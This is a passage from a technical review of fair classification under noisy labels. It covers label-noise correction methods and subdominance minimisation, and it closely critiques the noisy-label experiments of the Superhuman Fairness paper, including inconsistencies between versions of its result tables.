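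The safest way to learn the flip rates is to check some labels by hand. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) calculate in *ProbLog4Fairness* that checking 184 people whose true label is positive is enough to estimate one group's rate of missed positives to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. By the same formula, estimating it to within 2 points requires about 4,600 such people, but the full Adult dataset has only 1,769 high-earning women. The formula gives a worst-case bound, but ordinary sampling theory still requires about 1,500 people when the flip rate is near 20%.

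### Writing down how the errors arise

Adriaensen and colleagues keep the loss unchanged and apply the label errors to the model's predictions. The analyst writes the suspected bias as a short program in ProbLog, a language for logical rules with probabilities. For example, one rule might be that a loan officer refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants from poor neighbourhoods. A neural network predicts the true label, the program converts that prediction into a probability for the recorded label, and training compares this probability with the label actually recorded. At decision time the analyst uses only the network. This method avoids negative weights and lets the analyst combine several biases.

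The method of Adriaensen and colleagues still requires knowing the flip rates. A 0.74 probability of a positive recorded label can come from a 90% chance of a true positive with 20% of labels flipped, or from a certain positive with 26% flipped, so learning the rates together with the classifier has no unique solution. Adriaensen and colleagues exclude such joint learning. In simulations with a true bias rate of 30%, their method was most accurate when they supplied the correct rate, and small errors in that rate reduced accuracy only slightly.

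They also tested the ProbLog method on human errors, using records of 856 students whose exam results are known. An earlier study had primed annotators to underestimate boys and asked them to predict who would pass. When trained on those predictions, the ProbLog method matched the real results better than other fairness methods did. Scoring the methods against the annotators' predictions instead wrongly made the others look better. The researchers took the flip rates from the real results, but a lender or court would seldom have such results. A simpler program that ignored false passes did even better, perhaps because only 149 students had failed, too few to estimate the rate of false passes well.

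### Repairing the labels

Another approach is to find the wrong labels and change them before training. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, compared six repair methods on nine public datasets. In each dataset, they chose a yes/no feature to define the protected group and changed labels at rates that depended on that feature. They then trained logistic regression on the original, noisy and repaired labels.

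One method flips the labels that a set of classifiers votes against most strongly. It restored the most labels, but a classifier trained on its corrected data was about as accurate and as unfair as one trained on the noisy data. A method that assigns labels by clusters of similar people kept the gap in false positive rates small at every noise level but lost much accuracy. A hybrid that relabels someone only when two different models agree gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness.

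One likely reason is that a repair model trained on biased labels learns the bias too, so it corrects isolated mistakes and leaves the systematic ones. Repair can also remove real uncertainty. If a method replaces every label with a model's prediction, women with a 40% chance of a high income are all labeled low earners, and the women's base rate falls. Repairing the test labels is riskier still, since three of the six methods made their own classifiers look more accurate than they were on the original labels.

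*GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) adds a preference for parity. Its method scores each label by the classifier's uncertainty, by how much it differs from the labels of the ten most similar people, and by whether flipping it would bring the groups' positive rates closer. It then flips enough of the highest-scoring labels to make those rates nearly equal. Sulaiman and Roy compared it with an earlier repair method, Fair-OBNC, on a million applications to open bank accounts, 1.15% of them fraudulent. They added noise by flipping labels only for applicants aged 50 and over.

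| Flip rate among applicants aged 50 and over | AUC, GFLC | AUC, Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| 10% | 0.843 | 0.783 |
| 20% | 0.799 | 0.752 |

The experiment suits the method unusually well. Sulaiman and Roy first shuffled the age column, so both groups have the same true fraud rate and equalising the rates is correct. Even at 5% flips, 82% of the recorded frauds among older applicants are false, so that group's recorded rate stands out. The baseline figures are averages over 50 random settings, while GFLC used one chosen setting. GFLC's target is the average fraud rate in the noisy data, which is too high, so it relabels some honest younger applicants as fraudulent.

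### Several decisions about each person

If several people label each case independently, a majority vote corrects many of their random errors. With a flip rate of 20%, a majority of five votes is wrong only 5.8% of the time. For the example classifier, this would reduce the false equal opportunity gap from 15.9 to about 10.7 points. The rate of disagreement also helps to estimate the flip rate, since two independent labelers who each err 20% of the time disagree on 32% of cases.

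Voting can magnify a bias that the voters share. Suppose five reviewers each approve 55% of men and 45% of women, independently of one another. The majority approves 59% of men and 41% of women, so a gap of 10 points becomes almost 19. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on this effect that grows roughly with the square root of the number of voters. They also prove that in a large crowd with enough competent voters, the gap after voting approaches the gap in the true labels.

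The true labels may differ between groups, so Singer and colleagues add a demographic parity limit. Their method, FairCrowd, uses the votes to estimate the probability that each person's label is positive. It then raises the cut-off for one group and lowers it for the other, by the smallest amount that meets the limit, and decides borderline cases at random. They tested it on 1,000 COMPAS defendants, each judged by 20 members of the public, and on 5,000 online comments. FairCrowd kept more accuracy than a rival method that flips decisions, especially under tight limits. Meeting the limit does not require true labels, but accuracy depends on good probability estimates.

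### When nobody knows the flip rates

Fogliato and colleagues do not assume that label errors are random. To bound the COMPAS error rates, they assumed only how many white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, not which ones. The same approach gives bounds on AUC, which are reached when the hidden reoffenders have the highest or the lowest risk scores. The recorded AUC is about 0.69 for both races. If 5% of white defendants are hidden reoffenders, the true AUC for white defendants lies between 0.63 and 0.76. If 12% are, it lies between 0.51 and 0.84.

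COMPAS also passes a calibration test, which asks whether Black and white defendants with the same score have the same rearrest rate. It would fail if as few as 20 defendants had reoffended without arrest, provided all had a score of 8, where the rearrest rates of the two races already differ most. In Pennsylvania sentencing data, a risk tool that Fogliato and colleagues built fails the test because it appears to overestimate the risk of white offenders. It would pass if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without arrest, meaning that police had missed 6.9% of white reoffenders.

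*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Fishman and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of analysis. The analyst draws a causal diagram, sets the largest share of labels that may be wrong, and adds any other assumptions. A solver then finds the smallest and largest values a fairness measure could take. The method reproduced the bounds of Fogliato and colleagues and can also handle people who are missing from the data. When Fawkes and colleagues assumed that errors do not depend on a person's features, the bounds became much narrower and the false negative rate had a single possible value.

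For a classifier trained for equalised odds on Adult, the upper bound on the equalised odds gap reached 100 points when up to 5% of labels could be wrong and up to 5% of people could be missing. High-earning women are only 3.6% of the people in Adult, so in the worst case wrong labels could account for all of them.

Across 14 datasets, demographic parity was the most robust measure and predictive parity the most fragile. Uniform flips only shrink a predictive parity gap, so the measure is fragile because the errors are allowed to fall wherever they distort it most. These worst-case bounds are much wider than the effects of random errors, and Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions and adding others one at a time to see which ones narrow the range.

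### Which people are misjudged

An analyst who knows the flip rates exactly can recover the number of mistakes a classifier makes, but not which decisions are mistaken. Suppose 20% of the labels for 1,000 people are flipped, and the classifier is wrong about 150 of those people. It disagrees with the recorded labels for 290 people, and the correction recovers the right total, (290 − 200)/0.6 = 150. But only 120 of the 290 disagreements are real mistakes, and another 30 mistakes are among the 710 decisions that match the record. Judging each decision by its recorded label would therefore give the wrong answer for 200 people, and the analyst cannot tell who they are.

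Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, call each of these 200 cases a regret. They prove that a person's expected regret equals the probability that their recorded label is wrong, given that label and their features. The corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues does not remove this regret. Nagaraj and colleagues show that training with that loss amounts to guessing, for each person, whichever is more likely: that the label was flipped or that it was not. The chance that every guess is right approaches zero as the dataset grows.

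One remedy is to flag doubtful cases. This method uses the flip rates to draw many plausible sets of flips, undoes each set, and trains a model on each restored dataset. The more often the models disagree with a person's restored label, the less the decision-maker should rely on a prediction about that person. The decision-maker can then check the label or decline to predict.

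## How can a learner do better than the decisions it learns from?

Correcting noisy labels requires some knowledge of how the errors arose. A learner can instead treat the reference decisions as a baseline to beat, and search for decisions that are more accurate and fairer than the reviewer's. This doesn't require a model of the reviewer's mistakes.

### The limits of copying

The simplest way to learn from past decisions is behavioural cloning, which trains a classifier to predict each decision from the person's features. The decisions serve as labels, so most of what holds for noisy labels also holds here. Random errors tend to average out given enough data, but the classifier learns errors that depend on a person's group or features, and it can magnify them. Suppose reviewers approve 70% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women, and nothing else in the files predicts which qualified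 people they approve. A classifier that always predicts the more likely decision approves every qualified man and no qualified woman, which turns a 30-point gap in TPR into a 100-point gap.

In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (2022), Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues point out that cloning can at best reproduce the most common action of several noisy demonstrators. Methods that match the demonstrators' average performance do worse when a few very poor demonstrations lower that average. Ziebart and colleagues instead set out to outperform every demonstration on every measure at once. They developed their method, subdominance minimisation, for control tasks such as moving a computer cursor, and Memarrast and colleagues adapted it to fair classification.

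### Scoring the reference decisions

Each reference decision is a list of yes/no answers for a set of people. Comparing the list with the true labels and groups gives K scores, f₁ to f_K, where lower is better. Memarrast and colleagues used four: prediction error and the gaps in demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive rate parity. Their published code, *superhumn fairness*, implements nine.

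After this point, training uses only these scores and never the individual answers, so the learner cannot copy a particular mistake. A careless reviewer only lowers the accuracy the learner has to reach.

The goal is a γ-superhuman classifier, one that with probability at least γ does at least as well as a reference decision on all K measures. This is useful when people disagree about how much fairness matters. Suppose the learner has an error of 20% and a demographic parity gap of 5 points, and a reference has 22% and 8 points. Anyone who dislikes both errors and gaps prefers the learner, whatever weight they give to each. Against a reference with 18% error and a 12-point gap, only people who care more than 2/7 as much about a point of gap as about a point of error prefer the learner.

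Memarrast and colleagues prove that any stakeholder who judges decisions by the chosen measures, and prefers lower values on each, will prefer a γ-superhuman classifier to a reference decision with probability at least γ. The guarantee does not cover someone who cares about a measure missing from the list, or who wants a particular group to do badly. Adding measures extends the guarantee to more people but makes a high γ harder to reach, because the classifier must do at least as well as the reference decision on every measure.

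### The subdominance penalty

It is hard to maximise γ directly, because it depends on a count. A small change to the classifier usually leaves the count of beaten references unchanged, and occasionally makes it jump. Subdominance replaces the count with a penalty that changes gradually. For measure k and one reference decision, the penalty is

[α_k(f_k(learner) − f_k(reference)) + 1]₊,

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The slope α_k sets a margin of 1/α_k, and the learner must beat the reference by at least that much to avoid the penalty.

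With α_k = 20, the margin is 0.05. If the learner's gap is 0.05 and the reference's is 0.08, the penalty is 20 × (−0.03) + 1 = 0.4, because the learner is better by less than the margin. If the reference's gap is 0.12 instead, the formula gives −0.4, and the cut-off raises the penalty to 0.

The penalty is 1 for a tie and higher for a loss. The total penalty over all measures, averaged over the references, is therefore at least the share of references that the learner fails to match. Lowering this average raises the lower bound on the share that the learner does match.

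### How the slopes are set

The algorithm chooses each slope to make the average penalty as small as possible. Suppose the learner's gap is 0.05 and there are five reference decisions:

| Reference's gap | Learner's gap minus reference's | Penalty at α = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.04 | 1.8 |
| 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.12 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 0.15 | −0.10 | 0 |

The average penalty is 0.44. A slope of 10 would widen the margin to 10 points and penalize the learner even for references it beats comfortably, raising the average to 0.58. A slope of 100 would penalize the learner heavily for the one reference it loses to, raising the average to 1.

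Memarrast and colleagues compute the best slope directly. They sort the references from best to worst and average them from the top until the average is no better than the learner's score. Here the learner's score is 0.05 and the running averages are 0.010, 0.045 and 0.063, so the averaging stops at the third reference. Its gap is 0.10, so the slope is 1/(0.10 − 0.05) = 20. A small penalty on large slopes, λ, favours a wide margin when the learner can beat every reference.

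Because of this rule, poor references have little influence. If the worst gap in the table were 0.60 instead of 0.15, the slope and the penalties would stay the same, but the average gap would rise from 0.092 to 0.182. A method that matched the average would then accept a much larger gap.

The rule also fails to reward small improvements when the learner's gap is worse than the average of all five references, because the best slope is then zero and the penalty is 1 for every reference. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), who extend the method in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, therefore suggest starting from a classifier trained another way, or keeping the slopes above zero.

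On Adult without added noise, Memarrast and colleagues report slopes of 62.6 for error (a margin of about 1.6 points), 35.9 for demographic parity (about 2.8 points), 6.5 for equalised odds (about 15 points) and 5.0 for predictive rate parity (about 20 points). The method that produced the reference decisions aimed for low error and demographic parity, so the learner had less room to improve on those two measures.

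### Training the classifier

Gaps and error rates are computed from yes/no decisions, which change abruptly as a classifier's parameters change, so differentiating them doesn't show how to improve the parameters. Memarrast and colleagues use a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning technique that needs only the scores of sampled decisions. Their classifier, a logistic regression with parameters θ, gives each person a probability of a yes.

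```
start with parameters θ
repeat until θ settles:
    for each reference decision i:
        draw a yes or no for each person in i from the classifier
        for each measure k:
            score the drawn decisions against true labels and groups
            set the slope α_k by the averaging rule
            Γ_k = average penalty over all references, plus λα_k
        g_i = (sum of Γ_k over k) × gradient of log P(drawn decisions)
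    θ = θ − η × average of g_i
```

For logistic regression, the gradient in the second-last line adds up, over all people, their features times the difference between the drawn decision and its probability. Subtracting it makes the drawn decisions less likely, and a high penalty does so more strongly than a low one. Over many draws, probability moves towards decisions with low penalties. The step size η was 0.01. (The January 2023 version of the paper prints the update with a plus sign, which would increase the penalty.)

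At test time the researchers gave each person the more probable decision instead of drawing one at random, which can change the scores a great deal. If a model gave every man a 55% chance of a yes and every woman 45%, randomly drawn decisions would have a demographic parity gap of about 10 points, but the more probable decisions would have a gap of 100. Low penalties in training therefore do not guarantee small gaps in use, so a separate test set is essential.

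### How well the advantage carries over

A reference decision is a *support vector* if its penalty is above zero on some measure or if it lies exactly on the margin. The other references could disappear without changing the trained classifier. Memarrast and colleagues prove that, on average over training sets, the classifier is γ-superhuman on new reference decisions with

γ = 1 − (number of support vectors)/N,

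where N is the number of references and each support vector counts once, however many measures it affects.

The proof rests on leaving out one reference at a time and training again. If the omitted reference is not a support vector, the solution stays the same, so the learner still beats that reference without having trained on it. Only support vectors can cause failures, so the leave-one-out failure rate is at most the share of references that are support vectors. This leave-one-out rate is an almost unbiased estimate of the failure rate on new references.

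In the five-reference example, three references are support vectors (the two with penalties and the one on the margin). The formula therefore guarantees only 40% on this measure, although the learner beats four of the five references. The formula is a lower bound, and Ziebart and colleagues include "at least" in their original version. With the 50 references of the Superhuman Fairness experiment, the bound cannot exceed 98%, because the slope rule always leaves at least one reference on the margin.

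Ziebart and colleagues also derive a bound from the mean and standard deviation of the total penalties. With 50 references, a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the guarantee is about 84%.

The support-vector result assumes that the references are independent draws from one source, that the combinations of scores the classifier can achieve form a convex set, and that training finds the global minimum. Memarrast and colleagues concede that the assumptions about the model may be unrealistic for neural networks. Their 50 references come from re-splitting one half of the dataset and are independent only if that half is held fixed, so the bound covers further re-splits of the same people but not decisions on new people.

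In the cursor study, Ziebart and colleagues recorded 20 people who each moved a cursor to a target 300 times. They used 200 of the tasks for training and 100 for testing. Subdominance minimisation beat 78% of the held-out movements on every measure. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a model to the demonstrations as they are, beat 50%, or 72% after the researchers removed slow movements from its training data. Removing slow movements gradually made subdominance minimisation worse, because some of them were support vectors that resembled the test movements.

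### What the scores require

Training, like testing, requires everyone's true label and group. An analyst who has those could train an ordinary fair classifier without the reference decisions. The reference decisions add a standard for how much error and how large a gap are tolerable, which labels cannot supply. Memarrast and colleagues accept that training directly for the desired trade-off should work better if someone can state it or a survey can elicit it.

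Missing outcomes are a further obstacle. Without them for rejected applicants, a lender cannot compute the TPR of its own past decisions.

The choice of slope cancels any uniform shrinkage caused by random label flips, which limits the harm they do. If flips shrink every difference between learner and reference to 60% of its size, the best slope rises by a factor of 1/0.6, and the penalty stays the same apart from the effect of λ. By the earlier formulas, this protects prediction error and predictive rate parity. Demographic parity is unaffected because it does not use labels. Equalised odds is not protected. At a 20% flip rate on Adult, a classifier with equal error rates for men and women appears to have a 16-point gap, so it can rank below a less fair one.

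### Inferring the intended trade-off

Subdominance minimisation helps a learner do better than the reference decisions, which is the least demanding sense of "recover", but it does not recover the trade-off that the decision-maker intended. Its slopes depend on how far the learner can outdo the references as well as on what the reviewers valued, so they are not simply the reviewers' weights, though they may look like weights.

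Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover the trade-off itself. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and searches for the goal that would explain it. Their method, FairIRL, assumes that an expert maximises a weighted sum such as

w₁ × accuracy − w₂ × demographic parity gap − w₃ × equal opportunity gap,

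and estimates the weights. In practice they use twelve measures: accuracy, three kinds of parity, and the positive, negative, true positive and true negative rates of each group.

The twelve scores give one point in twelve-dimensional space for the expert and another for a random starting classifier. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates the two points by the widest margin, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary is the first estimate of the weights. FairIRL then computes the best classifier for those weights, adds its point to those that the boundary must separate from the expert's, and repeats. The search ends when the margin is small enough or begins to grow. A growing margin suggests that the learner has overtaken the expert.

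The computation has access to the true labels, so without a safeguard it could produce a perfectly accurate classifier, which would make the expert's honest mistakes look deliberate. To prevent this, FairIRL must treat people with the same features and group alike, whatever their true label.

Blandin and Kash tested FairIRL using four fairness algorithms as experts, with 25 runs for each and race as the group attribute. They compared it with behavioural cloning.

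| Weights learned from | New classifier for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Adult | Closer to the expert's fairness scores than cloning for three experts, slightly further for the fourth |
| ACSIncome, Massachusetts | ACSIncome, Mississippi | Closer than cloning, except on predictive parity for two experts |
| Adult | Boston Housing | Very close to two experts trained on the housing data, reasonably close to the other two |

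ACSIncome is a larger alternative to Adult that researchers can divide by state, and incomes are much higher in Massachusetts than in Mississippi. The Boston Housing task is to predict whether a district's home values are high. Cloning cannot transfer between the two datasets because their features differ. The transfer worked best for experts that aimed at demographic parity and equal opportunity, which FairIRL measures directly. FairIRL cannot include predictive parity in its weighted sum because that measure's denominators depend on the decisions.

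Usually, more than one set of weights can explain an expert's choices. Suppose an expert could choose between 16% error with an 18-point gap and 19% error with a 2-point gap, and chose the smaller gap. Any weight on the gap above about 0.19 times the weight on error explains that choice. In a new setting, the options might be 25% error with a 20-point gap or 35% error with a 5-point gap. A relative weight of 0.3 would then favour the larger gap, while a weight of 2 would favour the smaller one. Blandin and Kash list this ambiguity as a limitation, along with the risk that the learner will pick up an expert's bias.

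FairIRL could also mistake random errors for a deliberate sacrifice of accuracy for demographic parity. Suppose an expert who cares only about accuracy has 85% accuracy and a demographic parity gap of 18 points. If 20% of the expert's decisions flip at random, accuracy falls to 71% and the gap to 10.8 points, because the flips pull both groups' approval rates towards one half. Subdominance minimisation doesn't infer why the expert made errors. The errors only make the expert easier to beat on accuracy and harder to beat on demographic parity.

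### Acceptable instead of optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Shah and colleagues' approach, focused satisficing, instead adopts Herbert Simon's idea that people facing hard decisions settle for what is good enough. It assumes that each demonstration meets the demonstrator's own standard, which may change with experience or fatigue and which the learner never has to estimate. If the learner does at least as well as the demonstration on every relevant measure, its behaviour must also be acceptable to that person. A version of the support-vector bound then limits how often the learner will fall short of acceptability on new demonstrations.

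This method aims to "recover" in the same sense as Superhuman Fairness, but makes a weaker assumption about the demonstrator. Shah and colleagues tested it on simulated control tasks, not on fairness. In a lunar-lander game with recordings of non-expert human players, one version averaged a score of 193, against 173 for the players. All five rival methods had negative scores, but so did three of the other four versions of Shah and colleagues' method, and the fourth scored 6.

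In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) address conflicting preferences. They draw on users' rankings of outputs to look for changes that leave every user at least as well off, whereas standard methods improve the result for the average user.

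## What happened when labels and attributes were flipped in the reference decisions?

Superhuman Fairness tested subdominance minimisation on reference decisions made from faulty data. Memarrast and colleagues used existing fair classifiers in place of a human decision-maker, and flipped labels and group attributes to make those classifiers err.

### Making the references

The researchers split each dataset at random into two equal halves and kept one for the final test. They then split the training half in two, trained a fair classifier on one part and used it to make a yes/no decision about everyone in the other. The list of these decisions is one reference decision. They repeated the inner split 50 times to get 50 references. On Adult, with sex as the group, each reference covers about 11,300 of the 22,611 people in the training half. On COMPAS, with race as the group, it covers about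 1,540 of 3,086.

To add errors, they flipped a share ε of the labels and the same share of the group attributes before the fair classifier saw the data. They compared ε = 0 with ε = 0.2. (They write "ε%", which would literally mean 0.2%, but they call the noise significant, and the size of the effects fits 20%.)

On Adult, the stand-in decision-maker was the post-processing method of Hardt and co-authors, aimed at demographic parity. On COMPAS, it was robust log-loss classification with an equalised odds constraint, an earlier method from the same research group. Log loss is the penalty that logistic regression minimises, and the robust version minimises it under the worst label probabilities that still match the statistics of the training data.

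The learner was a logistic regression trained on the 50 references, using the four measures in the tables below. Five baselines were trained directly on the whole training half. Two used post-processing and two used robust log-loss, each with either a demographic parity or an equalised odds constraint. The fifth, MFOpt by Hsu and co-authors, minimises a loss plus a weighted sum of the three gaps. At ε = 0.2, the baselines were also trained on flipped data.

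### The results

Each cell below gives the result at ε = 0, then at ε = 0.2. Errors are percentages and gaps are percentage points, both measured on the test half. The last column is the share of the 50 references that a method beat on all four measures.

**Adult**

| Method | Error | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Predictive rate parity | References beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 21.1 → 19.4 | 2.6 → 3.1 | 0.7 → 0.9 | 18.3 → 17.6 | 96% → 100% |
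| Post-processing, demographic parity | 21.3 → 22.7 | 3.1 → 14.4 | 22.0 → 8.8 | 39.8 → 23.0 | 16% → 86% |
| Post-processing, equalised odds | 21.4 → 21.8 | 11.9 → 15.7 | 0.7 → 14.0 | 31.4 → 14.5 | 0% → 66% |
| Robust log-loss, demographic parity | 28.1 → 38.4 | 0.4 → 2.5 | 4.8 → 5.8 | 12.5 → 11.6 | 0% → 0% |
| Robust log-loss, equalised odds | 25.4 → 37.8 | 15.4 → 11.8 | 3.0 → 2.4 | 11.7 → 13.8 | 0% → 0% |
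| MFOpt | 19.6 → 31.6 | 6.3 → 1.3 | 7.8 → 2.3 | 20.9 → 20.9 | 42% → 0% |

**COMPAS**

| Method | Error | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Predictive rate parity | References beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 36.7 → 36.0 | 4.1 → 3.2 | 12.5 → 3.7 | 17.1 → 17.2 | 100% → 98% |
| Post-processing, demographic parity | 34.6 → 35.3 | 1.0 → 8.8 | 7.7 → 8.8 | 17.4 → 16.1 | 100% → 80% |
| Post-processing, equalised odds | 36.3 → 35.1 | 4.1 → 14.4 | 6.0 → 15.8 | 15.1 → 14.9 | 100% → 88% |
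| Robust log-loss, demographic parity | 46.8 → 48.5 | 0.0 → 0.5 | 7.1 → 14.6 | 17.2 → 18.3 | 0% → 0% |
| Robust log-loss, equalised odds | 45.2 → 48.7 | 10.3 → 12.7 | 2.9 → 1.2 | 12.4 → 15.4 | 0% → 0% |
| MFOpt | 43.5 → 46.0 | 0.6 → 9.2 | 7.0 → 4.0 | 16.2 → 15.3 | 18% → 18% |

On Adult, the learner beat far more references than any baseline when the data were clean, and it stayed ahead with noise. On COMPAS without noise, both post-processing baselines also beat every reference, with lower error than the learner. The robust log-loss baselines beat no reference anywhere, probably because their error was high. On Adult they were less accurate than refusing everyone, which is wrong 24.8% of the time.

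### When the references get worse

On Adult, the demographic parity baseline is the method that produced the reference decisions. Without noise, it beat 16% of the references, and Memarrast and colleagues describe it as comparable to the average reference. With noise, its error rose and its demographic parity gap grew from 3.1 to 14.4 points, while its other two gaps shrank. The share of references it beat still rose to 86%. In the January 2023 preprint, which has different figures for the noisy runs, the baseline got worse on all four measures and the share also rose from 16% to 86%.

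The references must therefore have deteriorated more than the baseline, although both used the same method and had the same rate of flips. The baseline probably held up better because it trained on twice as many people and could use correct sex records at decision time. The references probably relied on flipped sex records at that stage, which weaken post-processing a second time.

The margins, the inverses of the learned slopes, show where the references weakened. On Adult, noise increased the margin from 1.6 to 3.4 points for error and from 2.8 to 9.3 points for demographic parity, but reduced it from 20.1 to 7.5 points for predictive rate parity. The learner's scores moved by less than 2 points on every measure, so most of the change came from the references. The learner's rise from 96% to 100% is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles noise.

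On COMPAS the references were weak even without noise. The learner had an equalised odds gap of 12.5 points and beat all 50 references on that measure, so every reference had a gap at least as large. Yet the method that produced the references was designed to equalise odds, and its gap was only 2.9 points when trained on the whole training half. The references were trained on less data, which may explain part of the difference. Such references are easy to beat, which fits the perfect scores of the two post-processing baselines.

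### A learner that rarely says yes

On clean Adult data, the learner's TPR and FPR were nearly the same for men and women, so its demographic parity gap is roughly the difference in base rates, 19.9 points, times (TPR − FPR). The gap was 2.6 points, so the TPR exceeded the FPR by only about 13 points, or at most about 16 after allowing for the small equalised odds gap.

The learner's error of 21.1% is 3.7 points lower than the error from refusing everyone. Even with no false positives, that improvement requires finding at least 15% of the high earners. Both conditions hold only if the learner found about one high earner in six and approved almost nobody else. In all, it approved about 4% of people.

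This is a legitimate way to beat the references, because none of the four measures directly rewards finding qualified people. Refusing everyone would also have done well, with no gap in demographic parity or equalised odds and a predictive rate parity gap of 19.9 points, counting only the people refused. At ε = 0.2, by the published scores, it would have beaten at least 43 of the 50 references on all three fairness measures and could have lost only on error. For comparison, Wang and colleagues' constrained classifier, which was 83.8% accurate on clean Adult labels, must have had a demographic parity gap of more than 6 points.

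The same arithmetic casts doubt on the learner's noisy result. With gaps of 3.1 points in demographic parity and 0.9 in equalised odds, no classifier could have an error below about 20.0% on Adult, but the published figure is 19.4%. The base rate of a random half of the file typically varies by only about 0.2 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### Did the scoring use clean labels?

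Memarrast and colleagues define their measures with the "ground truth" labels and groups, but they also say that they flipped the ground truth to add noise, so it is not entirely clear whether they computed the superhuman scores from the original or the flipped records. If they used the flipped records, the scores mean little.

The error rates show that the labels in the test half were not flipped. If 20% of them had been, even a perfect classifier would disagree with 20% of the labels, but the learner's error in the noisy run was 19.4%. The baselines also suggest this, since an error of 22% on flipped labels would mean an implausibly low true error of about 3%.

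The references seem to have been scored against clean labels. At ε = 0.2, the demographic parity baseline beat 43 of the 50 references on error and all three gaps, so those 43 had an error of at least 22.7% and gaps of at least 14.4, 8.8 and 23.0 points. MFOpt had smaller gaps than all of these but beat no reference, so those 43 must have had a lower error than MFOpt's 31.6%. Scored against flipped labels, a reference with a true error of 22% would have shown an error of about 33%. The demographic parity gaps suggest that the group records used for scoring were clean too, because post-processing pushes the gap between *recorded* groups close to zero.

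The instructions for the published code create a second ambiguity. They describe the noise option as changing the "predicted label" of the demonstrations, which could mean that the researchers flipped finished decisions instead of training labels. By the same argument, flipped decisions would have raised the error to about 33%, so the published figures fit the paper's description, in which noise enters before the fair classifier trains. This reasoning takes the tables at face value, although they contain several inconsistencies.

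### Figures that do not agree

On Adult without noise, the learner beat 98% of the references on error, 94% on demographic parity and 100% on the other two measures. Its joint score, the share of references it beat on all four measures, was 96%. But it failed to beat one of the 50 references on error and three on demographic parity, so if the figures come from the same run, the joint score should be 92% or 94%. The preprint has the same mismatch. The two sets of figures may come from different runs, or one may be a mistake. An error of one or two references in 50 does not change the comparison with the baselines.

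MFOpt's results are a bigger problem. In the preprint, its figures on the Adult dataset are identical with and without noise, although its score falls from 42% to 0%. Someone may have copied the row, or MFOpt may have trained on clean data both times. The preprint doesn't mention adding noise to the baselines' training data, but the ICML version does. In that version, three of the four noisy figures changed, and error rose from 19.6% to 31.6%. The fourth, predictive rate parity, still matches the noise-free figure to four decimal places (0.2092), so it is probably left over from the earlier table.

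The learner's error with noise also changed, from 20.3% in the preprint to 19.4% in the published version, while its error without noise stayed at 21.1%. The shares of references beaten did not change between versions. It would be surprising for all six Adult shares to come out the same if Memarrast and colleagues reran the noisy experiment, so those shares may belong to the older run. The published text also describes the learner as slightly less accurate than the demographic parity baseline on clean Adult data, but the table gives the learner a slightly lower error, 21.09% against 21.25%.

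The later doctoral thesis, *Distributionally-Robust and Specification-Robust Fairness for Machine Learning* (Memarrast, 2023), does not resolve these conflicts. It prints the noisy results twice, with identical slopes, and one copy is under the heading "noise-free". The noise-free results therefore have to come from the two versions of the paper.

### What one split and one kind of flip can show

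The 50 references are not independent. Any two of them share about half their people, and each person in the training half appears in about 25 of them. Memarrast and colleagues repeated the partitioning 50 times but do not say whether they drew new flips each time. If they flipped the records only once, a person with a wrong label had that label in every split, so the references shared many errors.

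The learner was also never compared with a new reference. The paper describes no reference decisions for people in the test half, so the reported shares seem to compare the learner's scores on the test half with the scores of the 50 references it trained on, which come from decisions about other people. This tests whether the learner's scores carry over to new people, but not how often the learner would beat a decision-maker it had not seen, which γ is meant to measure.

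The experiments used only one outer split, so we can't estimate how much the results would change with another test half. The test half of Adult contains about 830 high-earning women, and at the learner's low TPR the gap between the sexes has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A classifier with exactly equal TPRs would typically show a gap of about 1 point by chance, so the learner's equalised odds gaps of 0.7 and 0.9 points cannot be distinguished from zero. On COMPAS, the learner's equalised odds gap fell from 12.5 to 3.7 points when the researchers added noise. With one run at each noise level, it is unclear whether the flips helped, training happened to reach a different solution, or the change was partly luck.

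Labels and group attributes were always flipped together, at the same rate, so the results cannot show which kind of error made the references easier to beat. The group flips seem to have caused the rise in the post-processing baseline's demographic parity gap, because the method bases its correction on the recorded groups, which look more alike than the true groups do. Either kind of flip could have caused the baseline's higher error.

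The researchers also varied the noise on Adult, using references from post-processing and then from robust log-loss. They report that the learner beat every reference with slightly more noise. These tests stopped at flip rates of 10% and 8%, well below the 20% in the main tables, and the plots show each measure separately, not the joint score. The vertical axis starts at 40% for the log-loss references and 86% for the post-processing ones, which suggests that at low noise the learner lost to many more of the log-loss references on at least one measure. A further run on clean Adult data replaced predictive rate parity with the gaps in false positive and false negative rates, making five measures, but the paper presents those results only as plots.

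Memarrast and colleagues note that a dataset may contain noise even when none was added, which matters most for COMPAS. They also list the small number of measures and the simple model as limitations. They planned to repeat the test with decisions made by people.

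## How should the repeated splits and the noise be set up?

The design below separates the effects of wrong labels, wrong group records and chance, which the Superhuman Fairness experiment could not do. The example uses the Adult dataset and the method of Memarrast and colleagues, but the design suits any method that learns from reference decisions.

### The quantity to estimate

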